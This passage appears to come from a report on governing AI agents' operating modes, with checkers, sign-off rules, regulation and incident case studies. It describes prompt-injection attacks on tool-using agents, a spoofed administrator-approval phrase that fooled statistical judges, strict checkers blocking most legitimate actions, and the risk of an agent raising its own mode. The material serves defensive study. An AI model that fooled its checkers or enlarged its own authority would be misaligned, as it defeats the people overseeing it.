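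Soni used this method to check three related rules: no action takes effect without a valid token, each token works only once, and an agent does nothing after its supervisor stops it. All three held in each of the model's 291 reachable states. A separate model of an agent that plans and uses tools had 273 reachable states. It satisfied five rules, including that the agent stays within its budget and that using several tools in parallel doesn't open a second route to an action.

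A model checker that always reported success would produce the same results, so Soni also tested the checker on deliberately broken models. One let an action bypass the token check, another let an agent act after being stopped, and a third let an agent reuse a token. The checker caught them in 4, 8 and 5 steps, respectively. It also caught all five broken versions of the tool-using agent.

These results hold for the models, which may differ from the running code. If the shop's model treats checking and paying as a single step, the program will find no error, even though the real code has two steps and can overspend. Soni tries to detect such differences by replaying records of the system's actions through the model. The model accepted a million artificial records of permitted behaviour and rejected a handmade record of a bypass. This test can expose a difference only if a record contains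 behaviour that reveals it. Soni also runs monitors in the live system, but they check only a sample of events.

The models are also small, so the search could miss a fault that needs more workers or steps than they contain. They leave out the part of the system that estimates an action's risk, so the search can show that no action bypasses the checker but not that the checker's verdicts are right.

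It helps to write simple rules. Ray shows that a program can always determine whether a set of rules ever forbids anything, if the rules only cover things like spending caps and revoked permissions. If the rule language has only slightly more powerful counters, no program can do this in every case.

### Tests on language-model agents

By 2026 many research groups had built checkers for agents based on language models. Checkers that run fixed rules are rarely too slow. Kekatos and colleagues' checker took about 5 microseconds per event. *NOMOS* also reports decisions within microseconds, using rules that software derives beforehand from a written policy.

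Several of these checkers prevented every violation in their tests. Soni's system blocked all 432 test attacks, which used planted instructions to try to make a language model misuse its tools. By the formula for clean decisions, this supports an attack success rate below about 0.7 per cent for attacks of the same kind, but it doesn't cover new kinds that attackers may invent.

Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated evacuations with a planning program that had not been given the rules on sharing records. Without a checker to enforce the rules, the planner broke them in 77 per cent of evacuations and delivered the record every time. With the checker, it never broke them and delivered the record in 85 per cent. The checker intervened in 308 evacuations, and in 248 of them the planner found a permitted alternative. In the other 60, no permitted facility was reachable, so it was correct not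 to deliver the record. The researchers also tried a small language model as the planner, but with only 12 runs per condition. When they planted a malicious instruction, the model broke the rules in six runs without the checker and in none with it. They designed the attacks themselves, so an independent test might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

Researchers disagree about whether enforcement has to make an agent less useful. The answer depends partly on what the blocked action would have done. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks on an agent's requests and on the state of a database increased the number of tasks the agent completed. Without the checks, forbidden actions would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish. If the checker stops the refund agent from paying the wrong customer, for example, the right customer can still get the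 money.

It also matters whether a blocked agent has another action to try. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and software verifies it against the rules before the agent uses any tool. If the checker later blocks an action, the agent uses the plan to return to a permitted course. *Soteria* reports no violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best competing methods. The survey describes a similar result for Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one.

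Most of these guarantees cover only a short stretch of an agent's work. According to the survey, monitors such as AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard check one or a few steps ahead. This is enough to enforce a spending cap, but it may not be enough for an agent that reorganises a warehouse over several days, since an early permitted step could leave it with no safe way to finish.

Ramaswamy and Wang (2026), in *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, extend the approach to groups of robots. Their system gives each robot one of five "gears", which determine what it may do, and falls back to a safer state when something goes wrong. Ramaswamy and Wang prove that the robots never collide under the assumptions they state, but the proof doesn't apply if, for example, a real sensor breaks in a way they didn't anticipate. In 10,000 simulated runs of a three-robot assembly cell, the system detected 99.6 per cent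 of anomalies, compared with 2.1 per cent for a version designed for a single robot.

### Harms that no rule can catch

A checker can only prevent a violation that can be detected at a definite moment. It can enforce "Never pay more than 200 euros" by refusing any larger payment, but it can't enforce "Every accepted return eventually leads to a refund", because however long the customer has waited, the refund might still come tomorrow. Adding a deadline of 14 days lets the checker detect a missed refund, but if it can only refuse actions, it still can't make the agent pay. The shop needs another program or a clerk to pay the refunds that the agent has missed.

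Other harms are hard to express as a condition on a single action. Suppose the agent refuses refunds more often to customers who write poor English than to others with the same claim. Each refusal may comply with the refund policy, and the unfairness is visible only across hundreds of cases. The shop can look for it in the records afterwards, but no limit in the payment system will prevent it.

The shop may also need to forbid actions that can only be detected by interpreting meaning, such as sending an email that reveals another customer's personal data. No exact test catches every such email. The usual solution is to check emails with a second statistical model, but it will sometimes block acceptable emails and miss ones that should be blocked.

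### False refusals

Ray measured how much useful work a strict checker can block. A language-model agent performed 949 test tasks containing planted instructions meant to turn it against its user. Without a checker, 45 attacks succeeded. When a second model strictly checked each action, only 4 succeeded, but the checker blocked 78 per cent of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A more lenient checker blocked 12 per cent of actions and let 30 attacks succeed, an improvement over no checker that could be due to chance.

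Refusals also change what an agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The shop therefore can't predict a checker's effect by applying it to old logs. It has to run the agent and the checker together, first in the simulator.

False refusals can weaken safety. If the checker rejects forty good refunds a day, the clerks who handle them will ask for higher limits, and someone may switch it off. Uber introduced its one-second delay in response to the same problem. The shop should count false refusals during testing and decide beforehand how many it can tolerate. A sudden rise in refusals is a reason to consider moving the agent to a lower mode.

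### Checkers that are statistical models

Some checkers combine exact rules with a language model. In *ActGov* (2026), fixed rules determine the decision, but a language model supplies some of the facts, such as where a value in the agent's request came from. If the model gets the source wrong, the rules can give the wrong verdict even when applied correctly. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines exact checks with a model that estimates a probability and allows the action if the estimate passes a threshold.

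A checker of this kind lowers the chance of a violation without ruling it out. Suppose a fraction *q* of the agent's actions would break the rule, the checker misses a fraction *β* of these, and each action is independent of the others. Ray gives the probability of at least one violation in *H* actions as

1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*.

If 1 per cent of the refund agent's 400 daily emails would reveal personal data and the checker misses 5 per cent of those, the probability of at least one leak is 18 per cent each day, and the shop would leak data once every five days on average. The leaks are unlikely to be independent, because someone who finds a message that gets past the checker will use it again.

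Statistical methods can set the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen figure, provided that future violations resemble the examples used to set it. Ray tried this with 23 judging models and a target of 5 per cent, and for every model the only threshold that met the target blocked everything. The test had 35 harmful examples, with half available for setting the threshold each time, which is too few to support a 5 per cent target. A team with several hundred examples could do better.

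More examples won't help against someone who writes messages to fool the checker. Ray added a short phrase to the text under review, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

The shop can still use a statistical checker for harms it can't define exactly, but it shouldn't call the result an invariant. Limits on amounts, recipients and permissions need exact rules.

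## Who may switch modes

The shop needs rules about who may change the refund agent's mode, just as it needs to prevent people from raising the payment system's 200-euro limit on a whim. If a developer can move the agent from shadow to live mode alone, the shadow run and the criteria for going live offer little protection. The rules should let people reduce the agent's power easily but make it hard to increase.

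### The principles

The agent must never raise its own mode. An agent that misjudges refunds may also misjudge its own reliability, and a customer who can manipulate its answers might get it to raise its mode. Smith and Pai (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, propose a strict version of this rule for agents that repair routers and similar equipment. Such an agent may not change its own configuration, safety settings or list of permitted actions, even if the language model it consults recommends the change. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no official standing and has expired, but it discusses authority in unusual detail.

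Smith and Pai don't let the agent suggest changes to the rules that govern it. Yang allows an agent to request authorisation, but any expansion of its authority needs approval through a channel the owner controls. Requests are harmless if nobody treats them as evidence that the agent should have more authority. When forty claims a day exceed the refund agent's limit, the shop can see that from its own queue and doesn't need the agent to argue for a higher limit.

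Anyone on duty or an automatic trigger may lower the mode. Suppose stopping the agent costs the shop 300 euros in overtime, whether or not the agent is faulty, and leaving a faulty agent running costs 5,000 euros. If the agent is faulty with probability *p*, leaving it running costs 5,000 × *p* euros on average, so stopping it is cheaper whenever *p* is above 6 per cent. A clerk who is 90 per cent sure that the agent is fine should therefore stop it, without having to convince a manager first.

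Smith and Pai want a human operator's order to take effect at once, with no confirmation step. They also require several independent ways to intervene, including a full shutdown and a pause in which the agent keeps monitoring but changes nothing. If the agent can't reach a person through any of its notification channels, it must switch to monitoring. The shop could apply the same rule whenever no clerk is logged in.

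A clerk who fears for her job might stop the agent every morning. The shop can record each stop and discuss it afterwards, but requiring a justification beforehand will also prevent necessary stops. Permission to stop the agent doesn't include permission to restart it, because a restart is an upward switch.

Only a named person who didn't build the agent and isn't rewarded for its launch may move it to a higher mode. Builders tend to test for the failures they thought of, and someone whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably. The person should be named because a committee can approve something that none of its members would have approved alone.

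A signer from outside the project will understand it less well than its builders do. Writing the criteria before the shadow run reduces this drawback. The signer then has to establish that reviewers checked enough decisions, that the number of serious errors they found is within the limit set by the criteria, and that all the decisions came from the version now up for approval. She can question the builders about anything else.

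When a mistake would be very harmful or impossible to undo, two people should sign off on the switch. If each would approve an unfit agent 10 per cent of the time, and they judge independently, both will approve it 1 per cent of the time. But if the second person copies the first person's decision half the time, both will approve it 5.5 per cent of the time, since 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055. The second signer should therefore decide before learning the first signer's decision.

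Requiring two keys adds much less protection when one person holds both than when two people hold one each. Smith and Pai use the term "two-key activation" for a pair of settings that an operator has to change before the agent can touch real equipment. One enables repairs and the other turns off a dry-run mode. This prevents accidents, but a reckless operator can change both.

Every grant needs a scope and an expiry date, so that the agent loses its power if everyone forgets about the grant. In a design that Yang has proposed but not implemented, a separate service lends the agent credentials for short periods and narrow purposes, so an expired permission stops working without anyone having to act. But a manager who has to renew thirty grants a month will soon stop reading them, so the shop should keep the number of grants small and demand fresh figures for each renewal.

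### Trading algorithms

Among the laws considered here, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading come closest to these principles. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 applies to investment firms whose software places orders on financial markets. Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.

Article 7 requires firms to test an algorithm in an environment separate from the one where they trade, to check that it behaves as intended. Article 8 requires them to set limits before launch on the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions and the number of trading venues. Firms must also record every material change to the software, including when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

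The regulation is less strict about independence than the shop should be. It requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trades, and it gives compliance and risk staff authority to challenge traders. But Article 5 doesn't explicitly require the person who authorises an algorithm to be independent of its builders. On its wording alone, a firm could designate the head of the trading desk that wants to use the algorithm.

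Lowering the mode takes more than one mechanism. The "kill functionality" in Article 12 lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The algorithm can still send new ones, so Article 14 separately requires firms to be able to shut it down without creating disorder in the market. The shop also needs both mechanisms, because stopping the agent won't recall refunds already waiting in the payment queue. Article 15 also requires the trading system to switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated staff member re-enables it.

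The authorisation rule covers only algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises EU financial markets, explains what counts as algorithmic trading. Software that sets an order's price, timing or quantity counts, even if a trader has to approve every order before it goes out. ESMA excludes software that only tells a trader about an opportunity, provided that no algorithm carries out the trade.

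Under ESMA's reasoning, the rules would cover the refund agent's approval mode but not its advisory mode. The shop should make the same distinction and require a grant for approval mode, because a hurried clerk is a weak safeguard.

ESMA's briefing, which isn't binding, also describes who may change a limit. A trader should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Risk management and compliance should take part in any revision, and traders shouldn't get around the block by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA wrote this part after a 2024 review found that firms' practices often diverged and were "not always robust". The review was prompted by a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022.

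### Machines with a mode selector

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, a machine whose operating modes call for different protective measures or working procedures must have a mode selector that can be locked in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to one mode. Manufacturers may instead use another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator, which is roughly what logins with different permissions do in software.

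The selected mode overrides every other mode but never the emergency stop. Releasing the emergency stop may only permit a restart, so somebody has to take a second, deliberate step to restart the machine. The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. That exception may suit a conveyor belt that pauses when a box blocks its sensor, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that somebody stopped because its decisions looked wrong, since the fault may still be there.

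Some maintenance requires a machine to run with a guard removed. The selector must then disable all other modes, allow hazardous functions only while the operator holds a control, restrict them to conditions of reduced risk and stop anyone from triggering them through the machine's sensors. If the manufacturer can't meet all these conditions at once, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe. Similarly, if the shop's engineers need to turn off the fraud filter for a test, the same switch should cut the agent's payment limit to a few euros.

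If a vehicle or other mobile machine works autonomously and has a supervisory function, the regulation allows a remote supervisor only to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do so only while able to see, directly or indirectly, where the machine is moving and working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function isn't active. By analogy, a manager shouldn't be able to restart the refund agent from a phone that doesn't show what the agent has been doing.

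The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. A Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the EU changed its AI legislation in July 2026 confirms the date.

### Permits for roads and for real-world tests

In California, the decision belongs to an outside authority, the Department of Motor Vehicles. It issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company therefore can't turn a successful test into a commercial service on its own. The department proposed new conditions in 2025, so applicants need to work from the current regulations.

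Separate permits also let the authority lower the mode by one step. In October 2023 the department suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, but not its permit for testing with a safety driver. Cruise could still have collected evidence on the road with a person ready to take over.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real conditions, outside the supervised test schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The company submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants generally have to give informed consent and may withdraw at any time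 without giving a reason. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The EU's amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 60 is in a different chapter from those obligations, and under the Act's original timetable it has applied since 2 August 2026. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, so in some countries Article 60 may be the only route for testing until then. The amendments changed many provisions, so anyone planning a test should check the consolidated text.

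| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules | A person designated by senior management | Tests outside the trading environment, with limits set before launch | No expiry date, but yearly validation and a new authorisation for each substantial update | The firm, by cancelling orders or shutting the algorithm down; an automatic cut-off after repeated executions |
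| EU Machinery Regulation | An operator with access to the mode selector | The manufacturer's risk assessment and a conformity assessment | Until an operator selects another mode | Whoever reaches the emergency stop; authorities can order the product off the market |
| California's permits | The Department of Motor Vehicles | The manufacturer's application, which relies largely on its own tests and declarations | As long as the company holds the permit for that stage | The department |
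| AI Act, Article 60 | The market surveillance authority, in some cases by not answering | A test plan | Six months, plus up to six more | The authority or the company; each participant can withdraw |

None of these rules covers the refund agent, because it doesn't trade securities or move machinery, and its work probably isn't in a high-risk category. The shop can still copy their best parts, such as Article 60's fixed end date, which the other two EU rules lack, and the Machinery Regulation's rule on restarting, which is the clearest.

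### Internal sign-off or outside certification

The laws disagree about whether a company may approve its own system. Feng and colleagues, who name their levels of autonomy after the user's role, propose a stronger form of outside control called an autonomy certificate. A third party would examine an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run, given its technical specifications and operating environment. If a law or contract required a certificate, an agent certified for the level where the user approves its actions could not be run at the level where the user only observes.

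The best argument for outside certification is that everyone inside a company depends on its success. Even a financial controller who had no part in building the agent knows that the managing director has promised it to investors. An outside examiner can refuse to certify an agent without risking a career at the company, and has probably seen the same faults in other companies' systems. A certificate would also help people who have to deal with an agent but can't inspect it.

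However, certification is slow and applies to only one version of an agent. If an examination takes 60 days and the shop rewrites the agent's prompt every 30, the agent in use will never be the one the examiner approved. The examiner will also know less about the shop's customers than the clerks do. A certificate would also have to specify the agent's effect paths and limits, because its level of autonomy indicates little about its power.

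The outside examiner could partly solve the problem of versions by certifying the parts that seldom change, which are the checker, the limits and the procedure for switching modes. Someone inside the company would then approve each version of the agent within those limits. This works only to the extent that the limits contain the harm. A payment cap, for example, doesn't contain the harm from wrongful refusals.

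EU law already divides responsibility for assessment by type of risk. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The maker of a circular saw may do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The AI Act has moved somewhat towards internal assessment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that if the law on a product lets a company follow harmonised standards instead of getting a third-party assessment, the company doesn't need one merely because the product contains a high-risk AI system.

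For the refund agent, internal approval by an independent person is enough, because the shop can cap the losses and correct a wrong refusal. Outside approval is worth the delay when the system could injure people who never agreed to take part, as a self-driving car on a public road could.

### Developer, deployer or user

Suppose the shop bought its agent from a supplier. The supplier is then the developer, the shop is the deployer, and the clerks and customers are the users. All of them have some claim to control the mode.

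The developer can see failures across all its customers. If the agent starts paying a new kind of fraudulent claim in one shop, the developer can warn the others or stop the agent everywhere before they lose money. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), the World Economic Forum's guide for companies that adopt agents, warns that many agents may run on the same underlying model, so one weakness can affect all of them at once. But the developer earns money when customers use the agent more, and it doesn't know which refunds this shop's policy allows.

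The deployer knows the work, holds the payment credential and answers for the results. In trading, ESMA states that a firm that buys an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for compliance. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. However, the deployer saves wages when the agent does more, so it has a reason to raise the mode too early.

Users bear many of the mistakes, which is the argument for the right to withdraw in Article 60. A customer could have a similar right to ask for a clerk. Letting users raise the mode would be much harder to justify, because a customer would gladly allow the agent to pay more, and a clerk tired of clicking may turn off approvals.

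Each party can set its own upper limit instead of sharing one switch, and the agent may do only what all of them allow. Smith and Pai apply this to the developer and the operator. An action has to be on the developer's list of possible actions and the operator's list of approved ones, and an operator's block overrides both. In the shop, the supplier might support refunds up to 500 euros, while the shop might allow only 200. If a customer asks for a person, the agent pays that customer nothing and a clerk takes over.

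This arrangement makes it easy for any party to lower the mode, but it could let a supplier shut down a business that depends on its agent. The shop's staff drill protects against that as well as against technical faults. The contract should specify when the supplier may stop the agent and how quickly it must explain why.

Someone inside the organization still has to approve the switch. The World Economic Forum holds the deployment owner accountable for the agent's results, makes developers responsible for the technical constraints, and has risk, compliance and legal staff approve the delegation of authority. This fits the rule that the builder may not approve the switch. The approver may still be under pressure to launch, so the organization has to check for that separately.

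### Emergencies

Suppose the agent has a good record so far but is still in shadow mode when the shop's parcel carrier collapses and 3,000 customers ask for refunds in one day. At 400 requests a day, the clerks would need seven and a half days to answer them all. A manager could fairly argue that the customers are owed the money now, and that a procedure designed for ordinary weeks doesn't account for the harm done by waiting. The argument is stronger where a delay of minutes can kill people.

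But the agent's shadow record includes no day like this one, so it is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. People also check less when they decide under pressure. The manager's request would also require the shop to lift the daily limit, its main safeguard, on the first day it lets the agent pay anyone. At an average of 40 euros, 3,000 refunds come to 120,000 euros, which is 24 times that limit.

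Smith and Pai even forbid action in one kind of emergency. If two or more critical alarms show that a network is working out new routes for its traffic, the agent may monitor and raise alerts but not intervene, because its changes could disturb the network's own recovery. They argue that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. That is probably true in most networks, but not when a fault will destroy equipment before anyone can get there.

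The trading rules contain a narrow exception that is a better model for switching modes than either a ban or unrestricted permission. A firm may submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. This lets the firm decide quickly, but the risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so a trader cannot decide alone.

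The shop can prepare something similar. It could simulate a carrier's collapse, test the agent on it and draft an emergency grant that covers only parcels that tracking records confirm as lost. Two named people could activate the grant for 24 hours by phone, up to a total set in advance. Signing would take less time, but the same evidence would still be required.

If nobody has prepared such a grant, the shop shouldn't improvise one. An ordinary program can list the confirmed losses for clerks to pay in batches, which solves most of the problem without giving the agent any new power.

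### A grant for the refund agent

The World Economic Forum's guide recommends a written authorisation for each deployment, which it calls an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile records the agent's scope, operating context, authority and controls, the evidence required, the accountable owners and how often they must renew the permission. The grant below applies this idea to the small live trial. Its names and dates are invented, like the rest of the example.

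Under Grant 1, Anna Berg, financial controller, allows version 14 of the refund agent to operate in live mode from 9:00 on 2 November 2026 to 17:00 on 1 December 2026. The agent may decide 20 randomly selected claims a day for damaged goods and late parcels, and may refund up to 200 euros per order and 250 euros in total in 24 hours. It handles all other requests in shadow mode. Berg took no part in building the agent, and her pay does not depend on its launch. Her deputy, Tomas Lind, head of internal audit, meets the same conditions. Any clerk or manager on duty may move the agent to shadow or stopped mode at any time without first giving a reason, and the supplier may also stop it. The agent moves to shadow mode automatically if it tries to act outside the grant, its log stops recording, no clerk is logged in, or a reviewer reports a serious error. After a stop, only Berg or Lind may return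 it to live mode, and they must first record the cause and why it is safe to continue. A stop does not extend the grant, and any change to version 14, including a supplier update, ends it. A larger share of requests, a new type of claim or a higher limit needs a new grant signed by both Berg and the head of legal affairs.

One signature is enough for the trial because the agent can pay out no more than 7,500 euros, and customers can appeal. At full scale, the daily limit of 5,000 euros would allow it to pay out up to 150,000 euros in 30 days, so clause 14 requires a second person to sign.

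Clause 11 will sometimes stop a good agent. Over 600 decisions, an agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 has a 6 per cent chance of triggering the clause. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000, which is slightly too often to meet the shop's criteria, has a 45 per cent chance. The shop can accept that many interruptions in a trial of 20 requests a day. At 400 a day it would need a different threshold, because the clause would stop even the better agent about once every 25 days.

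Clause 13 applies even to a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt. One reason to be this strict is ESMA's warning that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The shop can make the rule less burdensome by collecting small corrections for the next version. If it lets the builders decide which changes are too small to matter, they will be deciding what the grant covers.

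Clause 7 sets the grant to expire on a working afternoon before the Christmas returns begin, so clerks will be there to take over the agent's twenty requests. If the grant ended at midnight on 24 December, Anna Berg would be under pressure to renew it without reading it.

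## Carrying out a mode switch safely

Anna Berg's grant allows version 14 of the refund agent to go live at 9:00 on 2 November, but someone still has to carry out the switch on the shop's servers. Even an authorised switch can go wrong. It may reach only some of the servers, or staff may still believe the agent is in its old mode.

Most of the procedure follows from one rule about order. The agent should get its power to act in an upward switch only after the checks that can be done without that power, and should lose it as the first step of a downward switch. This way, an interrupted switch usually leaves the agent with too little power, which is the safer error.

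### Which switches to allow

Four modes give twelve possible switches, because the agent could leave each mode for any of the other three. The table below proposes allowing seven of them, and it doesn't come from any standard.

| From | To stopped | To training | To shadow | To live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | – | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Training | Allowed | – | Refused | Refused |
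| Shadow | Allowed | Refused | – | Allowed with a grant |
| Live | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | – |

Approval mode counts as live mode here because the agent can reach the payment system. The agent is in two modes at once during the trial, so the shop should run it as two separate copies, only one of which ever holds a payment credential, and apply the table to each copy.

The system can be switched to stopped mode from any other mode, so nobody has to look up whether a stop is permitted. Switching from live to shadow is also permitted because it only reduces what the agent can do, and the proposals it makes in shadow mode may help people work out what went wrong.

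A stopped agent can't go straight to live mode. While it was off, somebody may have changed a password or the format of the order records, and an agent that resumed in live mode would first encounter the change while handling customers' money. Running the agent in shadow mode for an hour on the morning's requests would reveal many such faults. If nothing has changed, that hour is wasted, but clerks can easily cover for an agent that decides 20 claims a day. Where downtime is expensive, the operators could cut the shadow run to a few minutes.

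The shop also has to stop the agent before switching it from training to shadow mode. A simulator can leave invented customers in the queue, a clock set to December, or notes in the agent's memory about people who don't exist. If the shop starts a fresh copy connected only to real inputs, none of this gets into the shadow log, which is the evidence it uses to decide whether to go live.

In a switch from training to live, the same leftovers would also involve real payments. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had an accident of this kind in October 2011. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, describes how the firm tested its disaster recovery over a weekend. When trading began on Monday morning, one of its desks was still using the test data to generate price quotes, and the firm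 lost nearly $7.5 million.

Switching an agent from shadow to training mode risks bringing real data and real access into the simulator, where engineers corrupt records on purpose. If the agent kept running through the switch, it would still have its feed of customers' requests and its login for the order database. Stopping it first gives someone the chance to remove both.

Live to training is the most dangerous downward switch, because the agent might keep a working payment credential while it decides simulated claims. The agent would also abandon real customers. If it promised someone a refund at 10:59 and dealt only with simulated people from 11:00, that customer would get nothing. Before the agent enters the simulator, the shop has to revoke the credential and hand the open claims to clerks.

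### Going live in nine steps

One technician carries out the steps below, and a second checks each result for herself.

1. Verify the grant. The software that controls the modes checks Berg's signature, the dates and the scope in the stored original, not in a copy that somebody has attached to an email.

2. Confirm the version. Each machine computes a fingerprint of the prompt, the refund policy and the list of tools, a short code that changes if a single character changes. The technician compares it with the fingerprint of version 14. If the language model runs on a supplier's computers, the shop has to rely on the version number the supplier reports.

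3. Empty the queue of old proposals. After a 30-day shadow run, the log holds 12,000 proposals, nearly all for claims that clerks have already settled. If the payment system treated these as instructions, it would start paying customers twice. The technician moves them to an archive, and the payment system refuses any proposal that the agent made in another mode.

4. Test the invariant checker and the stop control. With the checker connected to the payment provider's test account, the technician submits a refund of 201 euros, which it must refuse, and one of 1 euro, which it must pass. Without the second test, a checker that refused everything would look sound. She then presses the stop button while the agent is busy and measures how long the last machine takes to stop. The agent is now in stopped mode, so she returns it to shadow before she continues.

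5. Issue short-lived credentials. Each live machine gets its own payment credential, which expires after 15 minutes unless the mode software renews it, and the software renews it only while the grant is valid. If the stop control fails later, someone can block the renewals, and the agent can then pay for at most another 15 minutes. The drawback is that a fault in the renewal service also halts the agent. The technician holds back all live claims for now, so the credentials are still unused.

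6. Confirm the mode on every machine. The technician works from a separately kept inventory, because a machine that the switch missed may also be missing from the switch's own list. She tests what each machine can do instead of reading its settings. The live machines must be able to reach the payment system and the shadow machines must not. A machine that doesn't answer counts as a failure.

7. Show the new mode to the operators. The clerk on duty confirms which claims the agent now decides. Otherwise a clerk and the agent may both pay a claim, or each may leave it to the other.

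8. Start with a small scope. The grant allows 20 claims a day, but the agent first gets one, and the technician follows it until the payment provider confirms the refund or the customer receives the refusal. She takes the claims in their random order.

9. Fall back if any step fails. Up to step 4, the agent stays in shadow or stopped mode. From step 5 onwards, the technician revokes the credentials and then returns the agent to shadow. If the machines disagree about their mode, or nobody can explain the failure, she stops the agent instead.

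### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight's much larger loss came on 1 August 2012, after an update that missed one of eight servers. To prepare for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, Knight had written new code for SMARS, which split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" selected the new programme on the seven updated servers but still selected Power Peg on the eighth.

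Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending new orders to the market. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

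Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the early stages revealed no problems. A staged rollout can reveal problems early only if the system does its real work from the first stage.

The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the update, and concluded that this simple check could have prevented the accident. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

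An enforced limit would have been more reliable than a double-check, which depends on someone being careful. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If Knight Capital had connected that limit to SMARS, its order router, the limit would have contained the loss even if nobody had understood the cause.

Knight's attempt to recover made matters worse. While orders were still going out, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is a common response to a failed update, but here the fault was in the old version. The shop should therefore fall back to a mode that permits less before anyone changes the software. Disconnecting SMARS from the markets would have stopped the orders, and the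 SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so.

The shop could repeat the reused-flag problem. Suppose mode setting 2 meant "live" in version 12 and means "shadow" in version 14. A server that missed the update would go live when it received the command for shadow mode, and could then make payments. The shop should write modes out as words and never give a retired word a new meaning.

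### A missile drill in combat mode

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy ship docked in Kaohsiung launched an anti-ship missile shortly before an exercise. The missile hit a fishing boat about 40 nautical miles away, killing the captain and injuring three crew members. *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (Central News Agency, 2016) summarises the defence ministry's investigation. Chen Ming-hsiu, the petty officer in charge of firing missiles, set the system to combat mode for two missiles. He then left a subordinate, Kao Chia-chun, alone in the operations room to enter the target coordinates. Kao then ordered the launch of both missiles.

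Only one missile launched, because a simulation device used in drills stopped the other from launching. According to the Taipei Times (2016), Kao had connected all four of the ship's missiles, although only two had such devices and the exercise was supposed to simulate a single launch. A vice admiral conceded that the instructions for the drill had been ambiguous.

*Soldier fires missile without any supervisors present* reports that, on the day of the accident, the navy's commander said the soldier who fired the missile had selected combat mode himself. The later investigation found that Chen had selected it. It is also unclear whether Kao meant to press the launch button, though the Taipei Times calls it an accident. If he pressed it as part of the rehearsal, he did the right thing for a system in simulation. If his finger slipped, the slip would have been harmless in simulation, but in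 combat mode it killed someone. Either way, the simulation device worked because it didn't depend on what anyone believed about the mode.

A rehearsal with armed missiles isn't training mode, because the effect path is open. The shop would make the same mistake if it rehearsed its switch on four servers that held real payment credentials and blocked payments from only two.

### A key left in the wrong position

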